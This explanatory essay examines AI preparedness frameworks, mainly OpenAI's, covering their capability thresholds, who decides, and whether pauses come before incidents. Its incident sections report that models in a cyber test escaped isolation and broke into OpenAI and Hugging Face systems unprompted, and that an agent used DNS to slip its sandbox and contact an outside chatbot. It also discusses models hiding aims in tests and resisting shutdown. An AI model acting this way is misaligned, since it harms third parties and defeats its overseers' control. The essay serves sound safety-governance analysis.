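# Preparedness frameworks for AI models: do they stop a release before an incident or only after one?

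## What a preparedness framework is and how to tell whether it acted in time

A preparedness framework is an AI company's published policy that links dangerous levels of ability in its models to protections the company must have in place. The name comes from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in December 2023. Other developers have similar policies under other names. The policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a short list of extreme dangers such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

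A preparedness framework is built around an if-then rule. The company names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, and sets a level of that ability, called the capability threshold, against which it tests new models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before continuing. These are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, limiting who can use it, and guarding its files against theft. The UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies set the thresholds and matching safeguards in advance, and be prepared to pause development or deployment (putting the model to use) if the safeguards are missing.

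Such a rule can only cover dangers that someone knows how to test for. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet to become a Tracked Category, and one is that it can be measured. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Other concerns, such as a model undermining its own safeguards, are Research Categories and have no thresholds of their own. Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no precedent.

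### From the first policies to a promised revision

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "Beta" version of its own, in which OpenAI (2023) credited the Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt something similar. The Beta had four risk levels, from low to critical, in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to score models before and after adding protections. It would release a model only if the score after protections was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It also planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better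 methods) more than doubled. OpenAI called its definitions of the risk levels "speculative".

Version 2 came out on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the changes: two thresholds instead of four levels, three Tracked Categories, and persuasion moved to the company's other rules on model behaviour and political use. The thresholds now describe only what a model can do, and a separate report assesses whether the safeguards are good enough.

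The two versions differ less than a side-by-side reading suggests, because neither bans a model for its abilities alone. Under the Beta, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" after protections, but it could release a very capable model once protections had brought its score down to medium. Under version 2, it can release a High model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

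*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the same month, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the framework generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so the post concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is serious because a company that decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient can satisfy the rule without ever stopping anything.

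OpenAI has since published other documents to accompany version 2 without replacing it. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, including one for harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

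On 18 August 2026, after a security incident and worrying test results, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) both described this as a rewrite, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify this. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a 17 November report on tests and safeguards, still follow the High and Critical thresholds.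 The April 2025 text therefore governed OpenAI's decisions during 2026.

### Where the rule applies in a model's life

In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, often with tools that let it run code or search, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Testers probe versions of the model during training. Employees then start using it in their work, and the company may later release it.

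OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The table compares these stages with the requirements of version 2.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What version 2 requires |
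|---|---|---|
| Research (training and testing) | An isolated environment without internet access | At High, security controls. At Critical, safeguards during development |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code, company infrastructure | At High in cybersecurity, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use. At Critical, safeguards as in research |
| External deployment (release) | Outside users and the systems they connect | At either threshold, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

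The High threshold's requirements therefore apply mostly at release. OpenAI may train a model with High biological capabilities, and let its staff use it, before building the protections against misuse that a release would need. During development, the High threshold requires security controls, such as protecting the model's files against theft. Only the Critical threshold requires safeguards at that stage that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the move from research to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

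Even the Critical threshold applies only after some version of the dangerous model exists, because testers can't find an ability in a model until the model has it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, proposes that developers do the risk management work before the final training run, which also keeps the burden down. Forecasts made then would come earlier than test results but would be less certain.

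### Declaring, protecting, pausing, cancelling

People who write that a framework "kicked in" may mean that the company declared a threshold, added safeguards, paused some work or cancelled a release. One of these can happen without the others.

For example, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This declaration was provisional, and the firm finding followed on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In August, OpenAI also announced new safeguards, including isolated testing environments, tighter network access and monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, but it did not cancel anything.

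Press coverage blurred these distinctions a little. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to the release in its headline but describes a pause in internal work. A caption in eWeek said OpenAI had halted frontier training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced only a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and a hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued.

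A declaration also doesn't have to delay a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November assessment that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with what it called its "strongest safeguards yet", which version 2 allowed if the safeguards were sufficient.

The outcomes differ greatly in how strongly they show that a framework restrains a company. A declaration alone requires little of the company. Safeguards take resources (OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference, or running of the model, that it monitors), but they prevent harm only if they work, and outsiders can seldom check. A pause has dates and visibly sets the company back. A cancelled release is the clearest evidence, provided the company cancelled it because of danger and not, say, disappointing performance.

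### What counts as an incident

Whether a framework acts before an incident or only after one depends heavily on the size of incident in question.

OpenAI wrote its framework to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No AI model is publicly known to have caused harm on that scale, so by this measure every stop so far has come before an incident. That is weak evidence that the frameworks work, because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Until then the safeguards had no severe harm to prevent, so only the record after that date can count in the framework's favour.

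The word can also mean a smaller but real event during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see the models' full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

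A rule about releases did not apply to this break-in. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, 日本時事新聞 notes. The break-in also happened during a capability evaluation, which is how a company is supposed to determine whether a threshold applies. Constantin, citing OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

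If events like the break-in count as incidents, the stops of August 2026 came after one. But OpenAI states that Astra had no part in the break-in, so the finding of 7 August followed an incident with one model and preceded the release of another. The pauses are harder to classify, because OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in its post of 18 August, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

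A model can also harm users and bystanders after release, for example when someone uses it to commit fraud or follows its dangerous advice. Such cases may be grave for the people concerned and still fall far below severe harm. OpenAI leaves them to its other safety work, and a company could follow its preparedness framework exactly while they became more common. They are evidence about the safety of the company's products, but only indirectly about its thresholds.

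### Four questions for every case

Because outcomes and incidents vary so much, readers can conclude very little from a bare report that a company "paused" or "triggered its framework." They need four facts to judge a case.

1. What happened first? The order of test result, incident and decision matters, and so does whether they involved the same model.
2. Which rule did the company invoke? A capability threshold is one possibility. Others are a security procedure, a poor result in an alignment test, or no written rule at all, in which case the framework earns no credit for the stop.
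3. What stopped, and for how long? Training, internal use and release are different things to stop, and a hold with no end date differs from a pause of two weeks.
4. What allowed work to resume? A new safeguard that someone has tested is a better reason than the passing of time.

OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 is one example. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a training task involving search found a gap in the isolation of its environment. It used the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the work stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

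So a small incident came before the pause. The reported trigger was a monitoring alert, with no mention of a capability threshold. Training and evaluation stopped for about eleven days, and no release was involved. OpenAI had fixed the specific gap by the time work resumed. In August, it had written that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the monitoring procedure was somewhat slower than OpenAI had intended.

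## How the High and Critical thresholds are set

A threshold gives useful warning only if a model reaches it before it can do the harm the company wants to prevent, and testers can tell when it has. Both conditions depend on how the company chose and worded the threshold. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI first defines severe harm, then identifies the AI abilities that could cause it, works out how the harm would come about, and describes what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen.

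### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI set its bar for severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost) high on purpose, so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. To find abilities that could lead to harm on this scale, OpenAI draws on its own research and on advice from academics, specialists, the US government and an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. An ability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta, the company behind Facebook:

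1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm. This excludes dangers that people fear in general terms but can't yet spell out.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm. A danger that nobody can test for stays out, however grave it is.
3. Severe: the path ends in harm on the scale above. Most fraud and bad advice falls short of that.
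4. Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes help that a search engine already gave. But scale, cost and the type of attacker all count as part of the outcome, so a known weapon can be "net new" if the person making it could never have made it before.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to head it off. This excludes slower harms that society could notice and correct.

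Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological threats from the Tracked Categories to the Research Categories, which have no thresholds, even though nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough. OpenAI explained that it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and that fissile material is hard to get. The first reason means, in effect, that the risk fails the second criterion.

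OpenAI also made autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown) a Research Category, because it thought the threat models were still immature. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted the nuclear decision but objected strongly to this one. A new benchmark that week suggested that models were already close to replicating themselves, and he thought it hopeless to defend only against dangers that can be described in detail. He also regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", which the 2023 Beta had listed alongside its risk categories.

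The second loss is smaller than it sounds, because the Beta never had risk levels for unknown dangers. OpenAI only promised to keep looking for them and add categories when needed, and version 2 also provides for periodic review. The objection about replication is harder to answer, because OpenAI could describe that danger well enough to define it.

### From a threat model to a threshold

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI writes a threat model that identifies the specific ways the ability could lead to severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, reviews and approves each threat model.

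OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, describes how OpenAI sets these thresholds for biology. The High threshold concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and the Critical threshold concerns an expert trying to make a new one. OpenAI looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which such people would currently fail. Novices lack hands-on laboratory skill, while OpenAI hypothesizes that the bottlenecks for experts include coming up with ideas and designing something new. A model that removes the bottleneck makes the threat realistic, so the thresholds describe that kind of help. OpenAI has developed three detailed scenarios for High, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and is working on four for Critical. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to refine the Critical scenarios.

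The cybersecurity threat model in OpenAI's system card includes three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The table gives the resulting thresholds for all three Tracked Categories in plain words.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
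|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US disease-control agency's most dangerous class; or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without a human |
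| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened (well-defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | With tools, finds zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without a human; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
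| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The thresholds follow only loosely from the amount of harm. In May 2026, OpenAI adopted a much lower bar for harm in its Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower than in version 2. Yet the upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity in the same document repeat the High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. OpenAI seems to use the harm figure to choose which subjects to track, and the threat models to set the thresholds.

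### A difference of kind

High means that a model could increase a known threat, such as by helping more people make existing weapons, while Critical means that it could create a new one. A model therefore doesn't reach Critical by getting slightly better at whatever made it High. In biology, the High threshold is about helping novices and the Critical threshold is about helping experts, so a design tool that only experts could use might in principle meet the Critical description without helping any novice.

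The distinction is less clear in cybersecurity. Both thresholds involve finding and exploiting flaws automatically, and much of the difference is in how many targets the model can break into and how well defended they are. In April 2025, thezvi worried that High was too high and that models might go from High to Critical quickly. That move took less than seven months. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

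Self-improvement fits the distinction worst, because one of the two tests for Critical is simply a rate of progress. OpenAI argues that this is a new kind of danger because, at some speed, new abilities and risks would appear faster than its oversight could find and deal with them. That may well be right, but it isn't a reason to set the threshold at five times the 2024 speed rather than three or ten times.

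### Words that need judgement

The thresholds contain no quantities except for the speed of self-improvement. Someone has to decide what counts as "many", "hardened" or "meaningful", and that decision can be consequential because a finding of Critical can require OpenAI to halt a model's development.

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical threshold's wording for cybersecurity. OpenAI's in-house experts set it to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas of their own. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

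Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra separately. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may just define "hardened" differently. Two successful in-depth attacks are impressive, but they aren't obviously "many". The case for "many" rests partly on the variety of flaws Astra found in other tests.

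"Meaningful" is similarly hard to apply in biology. Comparing models with the tools of 2021 gives OpenAI a fixed baseline, which matters because each new model might look harmless next to the one before it. But the baseline doesn't settle how much extra help counts as meaningful. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says laboratory studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI also chooses which scores on its own tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. For three new tests related to Critical biology, it based these scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called setting them "difficult".

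The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cybersecurity threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also pointed out that the High threshold depends on "automating" attacks, although a model could make human attackers far more effective well before it automated anything. The post nonetheless expressed fairly little concern about misuse where a company runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. If so, a threshold set too high in these areas is less dangerous, but only because someone would react to an incident.

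Vague wording can also make a company act sooner. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra on 7 August, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but version 2 leaves the decision to "holistic judgment", so the wording of the thresholds doesn't guarantee this caution.

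### Four weeks instead of twenty

The speed test for self-improvement is the most exact of the thresholds, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. The model must cause a generation of progress, such as OpenAI's example of the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Four weeks would meet that test, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The pace must also last for several months.

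During those months the company keeps producing new generations. At four weeks each, it could produce about three in three months, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. In six months it could produce six and a half, or two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. thezvi also calculated three generations for the three-month period, but thought four more likely because each new model could help build the next one faster. If GPT-6 started the acceleration, OpenAI would confirm this only when it had something like GPT-9 or GPT-10.

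OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator because it measures an effect of the ability, which has to occur and persist before anyone can record it. The leading indicator is the superhuman research-scientist agent, which testers could in principle identify before OpenAI put it to work and research sped up. The speed test is still somewhat useful as a backstop because it could reveal an ability that testers had missed.

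thezvi had heard that it was only a backstop and replied that by then it would be "way too late". The post also found the leading indicator very high. A threshold like that makes sense, it argued, only if the company acts when it thinks a model might be about to reach it. Version 2 goes some way towards this. OpenAI wrote that it would begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and that models it merely forecasts to reach Critical need extreme caution. In self-improvement, whether OpenAI acts in time therefore depends on its forecasts more than on the threshold itself.

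The High threshold for self-improvement has a different weakness, its baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biology against the tools available in 2021, but its help with research against working conditions in 2024. thezvi noted that, measured against 2021, OpenAI's models would already have been very close to High in April 2025. The 2024 baseline leaves out any speed-up that had occurred by then. thezvi would have preferred a stated increase in research speed, such as 50% or 100%, which would at least be easier to argue about than a hypothetical assistant.

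### What changed from 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave a reason for each of its four levels. In version 2, some of the Critical descriptions are easier to meet than before and some are harder.

In cybersecurity, the Beta's Critical level required a model either to find zero-days of all severity levels "across all software projects" or to carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. Version 2 kept the second condition but reduced the first to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This change turned out to matter, although thezvi called the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged". Attacking a hardened browser without human help is very close to what OpenAI described as High in 2023, when its example of a high-value attack was taking over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Under the old wording, Astra's attacks on the browser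 and operating system would have been good evidence for High but weak evidence for the first Critical condition.

Version 2 dropped two of the Beta's conditions for biology. The Beta put a model at High if it helped an expert develop any new threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats. Version 2 covers only highly dangerous new threats, and puts them at Critical. The Beta also put a model at Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. In version 2, help with known threats counts towards High. The new biological and chemical definitions are clearer, as thezvi said in approving them, but dropping the condition about weak new threats removed an early warning.

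The bar for self-improvement rose the most. Under model autonomy, the Beta rated a model Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. A model could also qualify by surviving and copying itself in the outside world, or by escaping OpenAI's security. thezvi thought each of these came well before a superhuman researcher and was already an emergency. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from the rest because it needs different tests and poses a distinct risk, a sudden acceleration that would be hard to track.

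OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, because they played no part in how it applied the framework. They did not restrict releases, since the Beta allowed OpenAI to release models at either level, and thezvi accepted that any decent model would be at least Medium by 2025. But the lower levels had let outsiders judge how close a model was to danger. thezvi had used them to rate GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, at about 2.1 out of 4 for cybersecurity. Medium for cybersecurity even had a rough numerical threshold, which a model could meet by more than halving the time attackers needed for key tasks. Outsiders can still follow a model's progress towards High through the test results that OpenAI publishes with major releases. For instance, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 78% on a test of debugging research experiments, below the score that would suggest High in self-improvement. But each result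 covers a single test, and there is no longer an official level below High that summarises them.

### Why persuasion went

The removal of persuasion drew the strongest criticism. The Beta's persuasion scale ran from content no more convincing than a low-quality article to content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model rated High would be as persuasive as someone able to change a country's course, and OpenAI thought such a model could dramatically affect elections.

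In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. It pointed to its definition of severe harm without saying which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where content came from. OpenAI would rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigating influence operations.

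thezvi concluded that the fifth criterion must be the reason, since manipulation is neither instant nor, in theory, impossible to reverse. The post saw some sense in that criterion: if people can deal with a harm after it starts, there is less need to stop a release over it. But persuasion could be an exception, because people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to undo the effect. Nor could society be expected to cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for the persuasive abilities of 2025, which were comparable to those of human writers. It doesn't explain why the old High and Critical levels had to go as well, or why persuasion did not at least become a Research Category.

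The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and describes no levels of ability. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. Such monitoring can only find manipulation that has already begun, so OpenAI has chosen to respond to this risk after the fact.

### Why companies use ability as a stand-in for risk

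The public ultimately cares about the chance of harm, and other dangerous industries set limits on it directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

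A risk threshold for AI would similarly combine a likelihood with a severity. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by more than 0.01 percentage points, which equals one extra expected death a year. A company that releases a model accepts some increase in risk, whether or not it calculates how much, but in 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much they would accept.

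The reason is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. An estimate for biology would depend on how many people want to carry out an attack, where they currently fail, how much the model would help them and how well the safeguards work. Testers can examine a model's abilities much more easily. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses it to decide which models face stricter duties. However, it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Ability is therefore a compromise between a measure that tracks danger closely and one that companies can easily apply.

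Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk limits and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map the routes from a model to harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. It would then choose safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way to decide which safety measures are adequate. An explicit limit would make it harder for a company to justify accepting more risk when a release is at stake. But it would also give the company a motive to produce low risk estimates, and someone would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

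OpenAI's method resembles this one, but it doesn't specify a likelihood of harm. Version 2 defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, and its threat models connect abilities to that harm. A High ability is one that "significantly" increases the risk, and safeguards must "sufficiently" minimise that risk. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for most categories, but it did not name a probability it would refuse to accept. An outsider who thinks the High threshold is too high therefore has no stated limit to compare it with.

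## What OpenAI's framework obliges the company to do

A capability threshold takes effect only when someone at the company decides that a model has reached it. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets out who makes that decision, what must happen next, and who has final authority. Whether the framework can stop a dangerous model before release depends on how strictly the people responsible must follow those steps.

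### From test results to a decision

Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them, and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts.

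If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each to specific safeguards. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any gaps in the evidence. OpenAI is supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard's effect and a level the safeguard must meet.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework does not list abandoning the model as an option. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave a similar instruction in the 2023 Beta, where it called pausing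 a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one.

The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

### Who can overrule whom

Appendix B of version 2 lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, accept whatever risk remains and release the model. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

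Only the board can overrule leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the board doesn't have to review any particular release, and leadership doesn't have to wait for its approval, so a reversal could come after the release. That may be soon enough if the model runs only on OpenAI's servers, because the company can withdraw it, but it would be too late if OpenAI had published the model's files.

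Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It doesn't expressly promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might not know if leadership rejected it.

The Beta gave the board a slightly stronger position through two provisions that Version 2 lacks. Leadership was to consult the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group, and the board was to receive a monthly risk report without having to ask.

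The Beta also assigned the testing and forecasting to a named Preparedness team, whereas version 2 refers only to "our team". According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Whichever account is right, version 2 obliges leadership to provide resources for the work but not to keep a particular team.

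### What High requires

The specific requirements at High differ between the Tracked Categories.

| Tracked Category | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
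| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Nothing further listed |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI wrote elsewhere in version 2 that every High system needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. thezvi took the row to mean that OpenAI would be willing to offer the public a model with High self-improvement abilities once it had secured the model's files. He also found it strange that only cybersecurity triggers the protections against misalignment, since OpenAI wrote that a misaligned model could cause severe harm in several categories. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, may be a second trigger, but OpenAI lists a misalignment report for any High model only as a "potential" response to it.

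The framework's most definite requirements are its security controls, which include limiting access to what each job requires, having more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, and keeping staff on call around the clock. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that most of the listed controls are general principles, so no outsider can tell which attackers they would stop from stealing a model.

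For each plausible known route to severe harm through misuse, OpenAI must show at least one of three things: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches the misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. For each route through misalignment, it must argue at least one of five things: the model can't carry out the harm alone, it has good values, it follows instructions that rule out the harm, people and other AI systems would catch it, or it lacks access to the necessary tools.

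According to the post, some of these arguments are much weaker than others. OpenAI would count good behaviour in tests, and even the record of earlier models, as evidence that a model has good values. But a model hiding its aims could behave well in every test and then, on rare occasions after release, do something catastrophic. Arguments about access and oversight don't depend on the model's good faith in the same way, but OpenAI can choose which argument to use.

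### The halt at Critical

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" in all three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The requirements at the High level can delay a release or large-scale internal use, but only this clause requires the company to stop building a model.

The halt on developing a Critical model ends when OpenAI writes the safeguards standard for that level. OpenAI does not need a test result, a fixed waiting period or outside approval to end it. Version 2 did not contain this standard. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Read literally, the clause would have stopped development of the first Critical model immediately, until OpenAI wrote the standard. OpenAI's leadership is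 bound by the halt but can also end it, because leadership decides on any change to the framework after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation.

Publishing a standard does not by itself allow OpenAI to resume training. It must still protect a Critical model during development, so it must also have safeguards in place and judge them good enough. The halt clause therefore constrains the company more than it seems to when read alone, although OpenAI makes the same kind of judgement about High models.

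OpenAI also did not define "further development". Training surely counts, but testing, safety research and everyday use by employees are harder to classify. When OpenAI first faced the question in August 2026, it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls.

### How the 2023 duties compare

The Beta allowed a model to be released only if it scored Medium or lower after protections, and developed further only if it scored High or lower after protections. thezvi called the move away from these limits a "rather large retreat on the commitments". But he concluded that it made no practical difference at High, where both versions allow a release once safeguards are in place.

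The old limits also depended on a poor test. To score a model after adding protections, OpenAI planned to run the same capability tests on it again. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them, but its low score is weak evidence that a determined user couldn't get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. OpenAI did intend to look for the "worst known case", but the post still describes the approach as deeply confused, and OpenAI called it "flawed" when dropping it in version 2.

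The change therefore probably had little effect on the chance that OpenAI would stop the release of a model at High. OpenAI dropped a clear pass mark that a weak test could satisfy. It now asks for better evidence, such as how much effort expert attackers need to break the safeguards, but sets no fixed pass mark for it. Under version 2, a strict Safety Advisory Group could find more reasons to object than under the Beta, but a lenient one could approve almost anything.

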